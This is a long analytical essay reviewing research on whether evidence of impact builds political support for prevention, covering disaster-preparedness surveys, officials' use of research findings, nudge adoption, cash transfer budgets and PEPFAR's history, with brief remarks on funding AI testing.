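Living through a disaster might make people want prevention more. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, tested this with a survey of 2,618 Americans. They asked people to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, then compared the answers with people's own reports of how disasters had affected them in the past ten years and with records of injuries and economic damage in their counties. Neither measure of exposure predicted how much people gave to preparedness. More patient people gave slightly more to it.

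The median respondent in Bechtel and Mannino's survey gave 48% of disaster spending to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly less than half, while Gilens and colleagues cite it as evidence of strong support because it is far above the share the government spends. Gilens and colleagues' reading is more convincing. By Bechtel and Mannino's own account, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received only about 3% of the total.

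Bechtel and Mannino then ran an experiment on evidence of impact. They told a randomly chosen third of the sample that, according to experts, more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave preparedness about $5 million more of the $100 million than people who read no such claim, who gave it about $44 million on average. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

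Bechtel and Mannino's finding is direct evidence that information about impact can raise support for prevention in both parties. But the effect is modest for such a dramatic claim, and it may not have lasted, since they measured it within the same survey. The claim also concerned a famous disaster, whereas an agency that had prevented a disaster would have to persuade people with one that never happened.

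They also asked about a dam that would reduce the damage from a future flood by $20 million, and randomly varied its price. Support averaged about 63 on a scale from 10 to 100 when the dam cost $14 million, and about 68 when it cost $2 million. The cheaper dam offered seven times as much protection per dollar but was only a little more popular. People seem to have a general attitude to prevention that depends only weakly on how good a particular project is. If so, even a careful and correct estimate of cost-effectiveness may do less to win over voters than the people who made it hope.

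### Imaginary governors and real ballots

A preference matters more to a politician if it affects how people vote. Gilens and colleagues asked respondents to rate four versions of a governor running for re-election: one who had increased spending on prevention, one who had not, one who had increased spending on relief, and one who had not. They told respondents that the governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. They also randomly assigned respondents to imagine that they had or had not voted for this governor last time.

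Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It also raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. The pattern held when Gilens and colleagues looked only at the first governor each person rated, so it did not depend on people comparing all four governors.

Evidence from real elections comes from state ballot measures, which ask voters to approve a specific proposal. Researchers found 12 between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of these on the ballot at general elections, and voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of all measures put to voters in this way over a similar period. One more defeat would have put the disaster measures slightly below average, so the comparison shows only that prevention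 was about as popular as other proposals on the ballot. Some of the votes also followed a disaster, when support was probably higher than usual.

But the measures involved real sums, including $800 million that Texas voters approved for reducing flood damage and $400 million that New Jersey voters approved for dams and flood control. Gilens and colleagues also found a poll taken about two weeks before the vote on California's 2006 flood measure. Among people with an opinion, 59.6% supported it, compared with 64.3% in the election. People voted roughly as they had said they would, but this is a single case because the researchers found no such poll for the other measures.

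In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers, tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support the project and officials explain why it is needed. The advice is sensible, but the experiment with governors didn't vary any of these conditions. The imaginary governors had no party, and no opponent called their spending a waste.

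### Whether voters and politicians know

If people want prevention and would vote for governors who provide it, the county results need explaining. Gilens and colleagues' main explanation is that voters may never find out about prevention spending. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, but a grant to strengthen a levee gives journalists little to report in a year when the river stays low. Officials may not publicise it either if they think nobody is interested. The survey avoided this problem by telling people exactly what each governor had done.

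This explanation is plausible, and Healy and Malhotra listed a similar one among their five possibilities. They found no sign that larger projects won more votes, but a project's size is a poor measure of its publicity. Gilens and colleagues also cite a survey in a large American city that had flooded badly shortly before a mayoral election. Most respondents had a view on whether government policies had made their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those views were related to opposition to the mayor. Voters may therefore judge preparedness when a recent flood has drawn their attention to it.

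Politicians may also contribute to the problem by misreading voters. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and both legislators and the public were open to spending more on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues, people who learned what their state was spending thought on average that it should spend about six times as much on preparedness and on relief. Yet the legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' preferences on preparedness than on relief.

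Gilens and colleagues infer from this that legislators wrongly believe voters care more about relief. A policy brief on the same research, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, also says legislators assume this and suggests that funding preparedness could improve their chances of re-election. But legislators may know that voters like preparedness and ignore that preference because, as the county results suggest, hardly anyone votes on it.

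A good poll might change the minds of legislators who have misjudged public opinion, but those who are right that they will get no credit need some way of getting it. To win over the public, Anderson and colleagues suggest telling people about past losses rather than asking them to rely on difficult predictions of future ones. This is easier for floods than for dangers with little history.

### Whether the findings can all be true

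The findings conflict less than the conclusions, because each method measures something different. Election returns show how people voted given what they knew, so they are the best evidence of what a politician can expect. They can't show whether voters ignored preparedness because they didn't care or because they hadn't heard of it. Surveys can show what people want, but respondents learn from the survey that the choice exists, and they give up nothing by answering. Experiments with hypothetical candidates show that people are willing to base their vote on prevention when they know little beyond a politician's record. In a real campaign, they also know the candidate's party and have heard about taxes, crime and the economy. Ballot measures involve real votes and real money, and voters can read on the ballot what they are voting on, but no politician's job depends on the result.

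Someone could therefore prefer prevention to relief and vote for a flood control bond, yet not know whether the current president spent $1 or $10 per person on preparedness in their county. If many voters are like this, the numbers can all be correct.

The two broader interpretations are harder to reconcile. The surveys are good evidence against Healy and Malhotra's claim that voters are interested only in relief. Gilens and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they conclude that the problem seems to lie with institutions rather than voters. Disasters receive plenty of news coverage, so if coverage were all that preparedness lacked, clearing debris and repairing public buildings after a disaster should have won some votes, but only payments to individuals did. Voters may not have realised that the federal government had paid for the clearing and repairs, or they may have known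 and cared less about them than about a cheque. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment in which voters learned about a real incumbent's prevention record before a real election would help to settle the question.

Voters may not need to reward prevention much for governments to spend more on it. Healy and Malhotra calculated that if voters valued preparedness as much as relief, an extra $1 of preparedness spending per person would gain the president's party about 0.22 points, which would matter only in a close race. But they also roughly estimated that a political incentive one-eighth as strong as the one for relief would be enough to produce that extra spending. At $15 of damage avoided for every dollar spent, the country's net gain would be about $4 billion.

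## Whether impact findings change officials' decisions

Even if voters never reward prevention, officials might fund it because they have seen evidence that it works. For this to happen, they have to take an interest in a finding, believe it, value a programme more when its impact is larger, and then change what the government does. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly with programmes unrelated to disasters. They have found that officials are interested in evidence and willing to change their minds, but that their governments often carry on as before.

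### What Brazilian mayors did with research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers reached the officials at conferences of the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that represents local governments. Brazilian voters elect their mayors directly, and mayors have wide control over local policy.

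In an experiment with 764 officials, about half of them mayors, Hjort and colleagues measured interest in research and its effect on the officials' beliefs. Each official first guessed how much a programme for very young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then gave each official 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and offered to sell them the result of a randomised trial. The official named the most tickets they would pay, and the researchers drew a price at random. If the price was within that limit, the official paid it and saw the result. Officials could not gain by misstating their limit, because it determined only whether they bought the result, not the price.

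On average, officials offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, for the findings, and 99% offered something. They offered about 9% more for findings from trials with over 1,000 participants than from trials with about 130. Trials in Colombia or Jamaica drew no higher offers than American ones, although Brazil's income is closer to Colombia's and Jamaica's. Because the tickets belonged to the officials, these offers show curiosity rather than willingness to spend public money.

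When the officials saw a result, they gave it about one-third of the weight in their new belief and their old belief about two-thirds. For example, an official who expected a program to raise test scores by 0.4 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the scores vary), and then saw a trial that found 0.1, would typically settle on about 0.3.

Hjort and colleagues didn't measure how sure the officials were to begin with, so they couldn't say whether one-third was too much or too little. But they could check whether officials gave enough extra weight to larger trials. The Colombian trial had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. If precision depends only on sample size, the ratio of the weight on the trial to the weight on the old belief should also have been about 11 times as high for the Colombian trial, but it was 1.8 times as high. Officials knew that larger trials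 were better, but they greatly underestimated how much better.

Officials also varied a lot around these averages. About 28% didn't change their belief, and 15% moved in the wrong direction. Some of this may be due to rounding, because they could answer only in steps of 0.1.

The other experiment tested whether mayors would act on research findings. At a conference for newly elected mayors in 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described several studies of such letters, including one from Peru in which simple reminders raised compliance by 10%. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. About 32% of the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised this by about 10 percentage points.

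Only 38% of the invited mayors came, and they probably differed from those who stayed away. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, and attributed the whole difference to the mayors who attended. An effect of 10.3 points among attendees corresponds to a gap of about 4 points between the full groups. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, and the result narrowly misses significance at the 5% level.

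Two other findings make the result more credible. More than a year later, mayors and the tax officials who worked for them still had more accurate beliefs about the letters. The session also had no detectable effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, so it doesn't seem to have simply made mayors keener on collecting tax. But Hjort and colleagues didn't test a session that recommended the letters without evidence, so the mayors may have been following advice from researchers at well-known universities and an organisation they trusted.

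The policy was also very easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and they bring in money the mayor can spend, whereas testing AI models costs money, needs rare skills and brings in no revenue. More encouragingly for measures that win no votes, mayors who couldn't run again were about as likely to attend and adopt the letters as those who could, although the comparison is imprecise.

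### How much more officials value a larger impact

Officials who set budgets have to judge how much a programme is worth. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested whether officials value programmes more when those programmes do more good. Their 2021 survey included 192 federal employees in 22 American agencies, according to *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that hosted the survey. Most participants were senior civil servants whose work involved evidence about programmes.

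Each participant read about six imaginary programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each one, from under $1,000 to $1 billion. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved its final aim or only a step towards it. They multiplied these together to get a measure of impact. Suppose a campaign reaches 1 million people and gets an extra 10% of them to click on an advert for a health group. If 1 in 100 of those people joins the group and benefits for one year, the impact is:

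1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years

Toma and Bell then estimated that an official's valuation rises by 0.33% when impact rises by 1%, an elasticity of 0.33. The elasticity would be 1 if officials put the same value on every person-year.

If the elasticity is the same at every level of impact, multiplying the impact by some number multiplies the valuation by that number to the power of 0.33. For a programme with ten times the impact, this gives:

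10^0.33 ≈ 2.1

Toma and Bell also tested two decision aids. An "impact calculator" turned each possible cost into a yearly cost per person helped, and a side-by-side display showed two versions of the same programme on one screen. The calculator raised the elasticity by 0.20 and the display by 0.26. When they estimated a single effect for both aids, it was also 0.20, which brings the elasticity to 0.53.

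| Impact multiplied by | Value multiplied by, without an aid | Value multiplied by, with an aid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 39 |

At a constant elasticity, value rises by about 26% when impact doubles, not by the 33% given in the Office of Evaluation Sciences' summary of the result.

An elasticity below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, since officials may value a programme for its political appeal or for whom it serves. But neither aid gave officials new facts about a programme, so some of the insensitivity must come from the difficulty of the judgement. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that Toma and Bell also asked members of the public how much people's valuations change when impact rises tenfold, and the most common answer was tenfold. In a parallel experiment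 with 500 members of the public, though, the actual elasticity was 0.21.

The aids lowered valuations of the weakest programmes and left those of the strongest almost unchanged. An agency with excellent results that used the aids when seeking funding would look better next to its rivals, but its own budget might not grow. The aids also had no effect on later decisions that officials made without them, so someone would have to supply the comparison every time.

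An AI testing institute would have trouble supplying the figure that an impact calculator needs. PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad, can enter the number of people it helps. An institute would need an estimate of harms avoided, which it doesn't have.

Toma and Bell also found that officials' valuations of a programme responded only weakly to whether it reached its final aim or just a step towards it, with an elasticity of 0.23. At that elasticity, if one programme had one-hundredth of another's impact because fewer of its early successes led to the final aim, officials would still value it about one-third as much. An institute that reports how many models it has tested may therefore get more credit than its effect on safety deserves.

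Real decisions could be more sensitive to impact than those in the survey, because officials often spend months on a funding decision and make it with colleagues. They could also be less sensitive, because Toma and Bell presented the facts about impact clearly and recruited people who worked with evidence. Only 13% of those they invited completed the survey, and people who care about evidence were probably more likely to do so.

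### Which features of a study officials look for

Toma and Bell told officials to assume that the facts about each programme were true, but in practice officials have to decide which findings to trust. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), a study from Harvard's People Lab, tested how 1,713 local government employees in the United States make that decision. Its participants were also mainly civil servants, with only 2.5% holding elected office.

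Spohn and colleagues asked participants to imagine working for a fictional city and showed them tables comparing two programmes on 15 features, such as effect size, evaluation method, cost and political context. The researchers varied each feature at random and asked which programme, if either, the participant would recommend. This design shows how much each feature changes the chance of a recommendation on average.

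| Comparison | Increase in chance of recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect rather than none | 28 |
| Favourable rather than unfavourable political context | 8.9 |
| Low rather than high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes rather than needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant rather than insignificant result | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants rather than 20 | 3.2 |
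| Randomised experiment rather than focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

Participants cared a great deal about whether a programme worked but very little about how its effect had been measured. They gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or a focus group, in which people only describe their experiences. Spohn and colleagues think a halo effect may explain this. Participants rated a study as more reliable when it reported a large effect, even though nothing else about the study had changed.

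This result suggests that a large claimed impact persuades officials, but that a weak study persuades them nearly as much as a strong one. An agency that honestly reports uncertain effects could therefore win less support than a rival that claims a larger impact using a worse method.

The wording of a result also mattered. Participants were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. A programme that cuts the yearly risk of a disaster from 2% to 1% reduces it by one percentage point, or by 50%. Both figures are correct, but 50% sounds much better, and an agency that gave only that figure would leave out how rare the disaster already was.

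Officials often can't find the practical information they want. Spohn and colleagues used an AI model to classify nearly 16,000 research documents. About 88% described the evaluation method, but only about 30% gave costs and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context. The model may have misclassified some documents, but the differences are large.

The sample may not represent local officials in general. Fewer than 1% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and 71.5% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing by making a recommendation.

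### What cities did with their own trials

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied what governments did after running their own tests. Thirty American cities had run 73 randomised trials with a "nudge unit", a team that makes small changes to letters and messages to influence what people do. When DellaVigna and colleagues followed up with 67 city departments, they found that the cities had adopted a tested message in only 27% of cases. Adoption should have been easier here than in most settings, because the departments had helped to design the messages and the trials took place in their own cities.

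The strength of the evidence barely predicted which messages the cities adopted. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25% of the messages whose estimated effect was negative, almost the same as the overall rate. Some of those estimates were probably negative by chance, but a city that followed its results would still have adopted fewer of those messages.

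The best predictor of whether a city kept using a message was whether the trial had changed one that the city already sent. Cities were much more likely to keep a new version of an existing letter than to keep sending an entirely new one. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so the cost of new letters doesn't seem to explain the difference. They concluded that the main cause was inertia. If a department already sends a letter every year, someone will send the improved version next year too, whereas somebody has to remember a new letter and take responsibility for it.

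Experts and practitioners who tried to predict the results overestimated how much evidence would matter, and campaigners for evidence-based policy may do the same.

The Brazilian experiment looks more successful, but by a smaller margin than it first seems. Even after the session, probably fewer than half of the municipalities whose mayors attended were using reminders. Hjort and colleagues told mayors about a policy that worked and measured whether more of them used it, whereas DellaVigna and colleagues compared policies with strong and weak results, which is a harder test of whether governments respond to evidence.

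### Whether good evaluations bring more money

A city can adopt a better letter without a vote, but the larger question for AI safety is whether good results protect or increase a programme's budget. *Program Evaluations and Policy Spending* (Rao, 2024) studied this for conditional cash transfers in Latin America and the Caribbean, which pay poor families on condition that they, for example, send their children to school. Researchers have evaluated these programmes so often that economists cite them as a success for evidence-based policy.

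Rao collected 128 evaluations of 31 programmes in 17 countries, with results from 2000 to 2015, and compared them with each programme's spending in the following year. Better results did not predict larger spending increases. The same was true of results that were surprising given earlier research, results that the researchers described in more positive language, and results from randomised trials. Rao also combined the evaluations in each country and found no link between the combined evidence and the country's spending.

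Governments must have known about some of this research, since about half of the evaluations had an author who worked with the government or institution involved. Rao still found no significant link when looking only at those evaluations.

Rao calls the result a "precise zero" and calculates that moving from a null result to a clearly positive one was associated with only $1.65 million more spending, less than 1% of the average annual change. "Precise zero" seems too strong, because the study rules out a large reward for good results but not a modest one. Rao's main regression implies a 95% confidence interval from about a 3% cut in the programme's budget to a 4% increase. The typical programme grew by 8% a year, so a 4% increase would matter to the people who ran it.

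Better results predicted higher spending only when researchers published within four years of the period they had studied. The coefficient implies a budget about 4% larger after a clearly positive result than after a null one, although Rao's conversion into dollars gives a much smaller effect, about 3% of the average annual increase. The link was strongest when the party in power at publication had also governed during the period studied.

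This might be because a government can claim credit for recent results from its own programme, while old results may concern conditions that have changed or a party that has left office. But Rao checked many subsets of the evaluations, and one subset could easily show a link by chance. Fast evaluations might also come from programmes that were already doing well politically. The finding is a reason to publish quickly, but it isn't strong evidence that doing so will raise a budget.

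If this is right, it is discouraging for anyone who wants support from more than one party. The evidence helped most when the government had not changed, which is when a programme least needs help. To survive a change of government, a measure would need results that persuade people who didn't start it.

Cash transfers, like the pensions that Campbell studied, have recipients who may defend the payments even if no one has evaluated them. Governments may have had strong political reasons to keep paying, regardless of what researchers found. AI testing has no such recipients, so good evidence might affect its budget more. The effect could equally be smaller, if evidence helps only when someone with influence already wants to use it.

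### Elected politicians and contested evidence

Most of the people in these studies were civil servants, who usually advise on policies or carry them out. Elected politicians decide whether a programme exists and how much funding it gets. They also have public positions to defend, and their beliefs about what voters want are not always right.

Hjort and colleagues found no sign, on average, that the officials they studied, most of whom were elected, believed only what suited them. Officials with high hopes for childhood programmes gave no more weight to favourable results than to unfavourable ones, and if anything they gave slightly less weight to results that confirmed their views.

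Other research on politicians is less reassuring. In *The role of evidence in politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues found that Danish politicians' prior attitudes biased how they interpreted evidence, and that more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (2024), Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians were more resistant than the general public to attempts to reduce this bias.

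The subject probably explains much of the difference. A mayor loses nothing by learning that a preschool programme raises test scores by less than expected, but a politician who has campaigned for or against a policy has more to lose by admitting that the evidence contradicts their position. If so, evidence about AI testing could persuade both parties while neither has taken a firm position, and could become much less useful once one of them has.

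Furnas, LaPira and Wang reported in 2025 that American congressional committees cited science more often under Democratic control than under Republican control. This suggests that a scientific report may reach a smaller audience among Republicans than among Democrats. It doesn't show that research changed more minds among Democrats, because a committee can cite a study to support a decision it has already made.

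Other studies found weaker signs of a political divide. Left-wing mayors in Brazil gave research findings somewhat more weight than other mayors did. In Toma and Bell's experiment with the American public, conservatives were less sensitive to impact, but according to the World Bank's post, the difference was no longer significant after accounting for confidence and skill with numbers. If the obstacle was the difficulty of the numbers, presenting them more clearly might help with readers in both parties.

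Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme lowered their opinion of it after seeing disappointing results, but also became less keen on running experiments. Members of the public continued to support policy experiments but lost some trust in the institutions that ran the programme. Explaining what people can learn from an unexpected result prevented part of this loss. An agency that promises a large impact and then measures a small one may therefore damage its reputation and weaken officials' support for measuring impact.

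### When a finding is most likely to count

Officials seem more likely to adopt a measure if it costs little, but a low cost isn't enough. Cheap reminder letters spread in Brazil, yet American cities often dropped electronic messages that cost nothing extra to send. The messages they kept were mostly changes to something they already did. For AI safety, this suggests that a new test will last longer if an agency adds it to an existing process, such as its checks before buying software, than if it sets up a new office that depends on a few committed people and is easier to close.

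Prior commitments can make officials more or less receptive to impact findings. A department that already sends a letter will probably keep the improved version, and a party that started a programme may welcome favourable findings about it. But officials who have publicly opposed a measure have a reason to resist such findings. Having both parties agree to an evaluation before anyone knows the result might reduce this resistance. None of these studies tested this, and a politician could still reject an unfavourable result.

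Results also need to arrive while officials can still use them. The four-year limit in Rao's data may not be exact, but AI models change much faster than cash transfer programmes. An evaluation of safeguards on a model its developer has since replaced will look out of date to officials, even if its lessons still apply. A smaller study that arrives before a budget decision may be more useful than a better one afterwards.

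Simple comparisons should help civil servants choosing between programmes. For example, an agency could use the same measure to show what an additional $1 million would buy in different kinds of testing. Such comparisons can correct a politician's misunderstanding, but they are less likely to move one who understands the numbers and opposes the programme for other reasons, such as resistance from their party or voters.

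## Programmes that could count the people they helped

The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) is the strongest example of a programme that won over both American parties with its results. Since 2003 it has spent more than $120 billion on HIV treatment and prevention in poorer countries, and Republicans and Democrats both cite the millions of lives it has saved. In 2025 a new administration froze the programme overnight, which tested how much evidence of its results could protect it.

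### What Congress knew at the start

President George W. Bush proposed PEPFAR in January 2003, when AIDS was killing about three million people a year, and asked Congress for $15 billion over five years. He signed the law in May with wide support from both parties, according to Good Authority's *PEPFAR has saved 25 million lives. Without it, millions will die* (2025). Antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, had cut AIDS deaths sharply in rich countries since the mid-1990s but were too expensive for most people who needed them.

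Congress therefore had good evidence that the drugs worked, but it couldn't have any about PEPFAR's own impact. It still had little in 2008, when Bush renewed the programme for five years. The renewal tripled the American commitment to as much as $48 billion, according to Scientific American's *U.S. global AIDS program slashes deaths but doesn't reduce HIV infections*. In 2009, after both parties had backed the programme twice, Eran Bendavid and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford published the first study to estimate how many lives it had saved.

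PEPFAR did have simpler results from early on. Its first head set up a system for collecting performance data, and later heads expanded it until Congress could see detailed results for each country. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most other foreign aid, reported mainly what it had spent. A history of the programme in Think Global Health notes that the link between treating a person with HIV and keeping them alive is easy to explain. Even a count of patients could therefore persuade people that PEPFAR was working.

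### Who else was in the coalition

Many of PEPFAR's supporters had reasons that did not depend on data. Evangelical Christians gave conservatives a moral case for it. In 2002 Franklin Graham, an evangelical preacher, held a conference on AIDS in Washington. That year Jesse Helms, a Republican senator who had long opposed spending on AIDS, came out in favour of funding drugs that stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Religious charities later delivered some of the services. AIDS Alert International's *Group of journalists say PEPFAR is too inefficient and political* reported a watchdog group's complaint that the money went to favoured organisations.

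HIV activists had campaigned for years for cheaper drugs. In PEPFAR's first two years, their protests and research helped push it to buy generic drugs instead of brand-name ones. According to a 2024 Brookings commentary, a year of treatment in poorer countries cost $1,200 per person in 2003 and $58 in 2023, so the activists also helped make the programme's results look better.

PEPFAR is an odd case of policy feedback because its patients cannot vote in American elections. The organisations that ran its clinics could lobby on the patients' behalf, and had their own contracts and staff to protect. For example, a policy director at the Elizabeth Glaser Pediatric AIDS Foundation, which runs HIV programmes in Africa, also co-chaired an alliance that lobbied on global AIDS.

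Politicians gave varied reasons for defending PEPFAR in statements collected by Friends of the Global Fight (2025), an advocacy group. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, warned that ending the programme would hand leadership to rivals such as China. Senator Bill Cassidy, also a Republican, called it "the epitome of soft power" and described it as pro-life. Two House Democrats, Rosa DeLauro and Lois Frankel, cited 26 million lives saved. That figure may have reassured all four that the programme was worth defending, but Cornyn's and Cassidy's arguments would be almost as strong if PEPFAR had saved fewer lives.

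### Where the 26 million comes from

PEPFAR's figure of 26 million lives saved is an estimate rather than a count. A footnote in its *Latest Global Program Results* (2024) credits the estimate to John Stover of Avenir Health, an organisation that builds computer models of epidemics. Such models simulate the epidemic with and without the programme, and the difference in deaths is the number of lives saved.

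An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose 1 million people take HIV drugs with PEPFAR's support. In a given year 2% of them die, and without treatment 12% would have died. The treatment therefore averts:

1,000,000 × (0.12 − 0.02) = 100,000 deaths

If a quarter of the patients would have got the drugs from their own government or another donor, PEPFAR prevented only 75,000 deaths. Clinical research can establish the death rates fairly well, but modellers have to assume the share of patients who would have found treatment elsewhere, because it depends on what would have happened without PEPFAR.

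The figure of 26 million lives saved seems to give PEPFAR too much credit. *Progress on HIV—Derailed*, from the AIDS research foundation amfAR, credits the whole world's response to HIV with saving 27 million lives. If both figures were right, PEPFAR would be responsible for 96% of the total. Yet it supports treatment for 20.6 million people, about two-thirds of everyone being treated, and in many cases it pays only part of the cost. The two figures may rest on different methods, but it seems unlikely that everyone else's spending saved only a million lives.

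Researchers have tried to check PEPFAR's impact against actual deaths, but this is difficult because official figures for HIV deaths in many countries come from models. *Assessing PEPFAR's Impact*, from the health policy research group KFF, explains that those models are built on the assumption that treatment reduces deaths, so using them to show that PEPFAR reduced deaths would be partly circular. The 2009 Stanford study had this weakness. According to Stanford Medicine's *Study first to show AIDS relief effort saved 1 million lives* (2009), it relied mainly on data from UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS agency, and estimated that PEPFAR had saved more than a million lives by 2007, at about $2,450 of treatment spending each.

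Bendavid and colleagues improved on it in 2012 with household surveys from 27 African countries, in which women reported whether their siblings were alive. This let them compare deaths from all causes in nine countries that received large amounts of PEPFAR money with deaths in 18 that did not.

| Adult deaths per 1,000 people a year | 2003 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine PEPFAR countries | 8.3 | 4.1 | −4.2 |
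| 18 comparison countries | 8.5 | 6.9 | −1.6 |

Mortality fell by 2.6 more deaths per 1,000 in the PEPFAR countries than in the comparison countries. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without PEPFAR. After adjusting for differences between people and countries, Bendavid and colleagues estimated that PEPFAR averted about 740,000 deaths from 2004 to 2008. KFF's *Estimated 740,000 Deaths In Africa Averted Between 2004-2008* reported the figure at the time.

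Hein, Bagenda and Luo (2020), in *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality*, reproduced the main result, finding that the odds of an adult dying were 16% lower than expected (95% confidence interval 1% to 28%). They also examined why a rival study, which stopped in 2006, had found no effect. When they cut Bendavid's data off at 2006, the estimate barely changed but was no longer statistically significant. The rival study probably stopped too soon and used national averages that were too crude.

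At the other extreme, *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries* (Crown, Stenoien and colleagues, 2026) estimated that PEPFAR averted 84.6 million deaths from all causes between 2004 and 2022, more than three times the official figure. That includes about 7 million deaths in 2019 alone, over twice the number of people AIDS was killing worldwide each year when PEPFAR began. This seems far too large, even though PEPFAR also strengthened clinics and laboratories used for other diseases. Mortality in the comparison countries was already low and had been steady for years, while the PEPFAR countries started much higher and had more room to improve. Anything else that helped them catch up, such as better malaria control, could be counted in PEPFAR's total. Crown and colleagues found that the two groups had similar trends before 2004, but the trends could have diverged later for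 reasons other than PEPFAR.

The 2012 study is the most convincing of these, though it covers only PEPFAR's early years, when the programme treated far fewer people. PEPFAR has almost certainly saved millions of lives, and few programmes of any kind have evidence this good, though the exact number is uncertain. Good Authority's article is by a political scientist who wrote a book about the failure of AIDS programmes in Africa but accepts that PEPFAR had a tremendous effect.

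### An objection the numbers could not answer

This evidence did not make PEPFAR grow. While studies in its favour accumulated, its funding stayed roughly flat for more than a decade, as *Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV* (Kates, Crown and colleagues, 2026) points out.

In June 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a report alleging that PEPFAR money supported abortion abroad. American law forbids this, and Think Global Health found no evidence for the claim. In *PEPFAR Has Saved Tens of Millions of Lives*, Onion-De writes that Representative Chris Smith, a Republican, accused the Biden administration of having "hijacked" the programme to help groups that favour abortion. Congress had always renewed PEPFAR for five years at a time, but in March 2024 it agreed to only one year, and that authorisation lapsed in March 2025.

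The dispute was about which organisations received the money and what else they did with it, so no estimate of lives saved could have settled it. PEPFAR had also lost some of the people who might have limited the damage. Only 13% of the members of Congress in mid-2024 had been in Congress when the programme began. Its earlier heads had spent years briefing members before each renewal, but it had no permanent head from March 2020 to June 2022.

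The lapse did less harm than it might seem, because Congress could still fund PEPFAR. According to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), the programme is a permanent part of American law, and only eight time-limited provisions expired.

### What survived the freeze

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of foreign aid, and a stop-work order then halted PEPFAR's services. HealthDay's *AIDS Relief Program Sees Drops in Testing and Diagnoses After Disruptions* (2026) reports that officials told organisations to stop handing out HIV drugs already in clinics. The administration soon issued a waiver for "life-saving HIV services", which covered treatment, testing and prevention of mother-to-child transmission. Most other prevention remained frozen, including PrEP (drugs that protect people who don't have HIV) for anyone who wasn't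 pregnant or breastfeeding. The administration later dissolved USAID, which had handled 60% of PEPFAR's direct aid to countries.

Congress was more protective of PEPFAR. Trump asked it to cancel roughly $9 billion of spending on foreign aid and public broadcasting, including $400 million for PEPFAR. In July 2025 the Senate removed the PEPFAR cut and passed almost everything else. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate's appropriations committee, had argued for removing it. Michigan Public's *PEPFAR escaped the rescission ax. But where does it stand?* (2025) reports that party leaders feared a revolt over PEPFAR would defeat the whole package.

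The $400 million was about 8% of PEPFAR's annual funding. The 2026 budget was a larger victory. The administration had asked for $2.9 billion for PEPFAR, and Congress provided $4.8 billion, close to the $4.9 billion of 2024.

But an appropriation only helps if the government spends it. In April, KIOS's *Congress gave money for global HIV work* (2026) reported that, according to people inside and outside the government, the State Department was deliberately withholding some of the money. In July, Kent's *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty* (2026) reported that 120 awards serving more than 8.7 million patients would expire at the end of September with no firm replacement. As of August, Trump had not nominated anyone to lead PEPFAR, and his administration was negotiating agreements under which most countries would eventually take over their own programmes.

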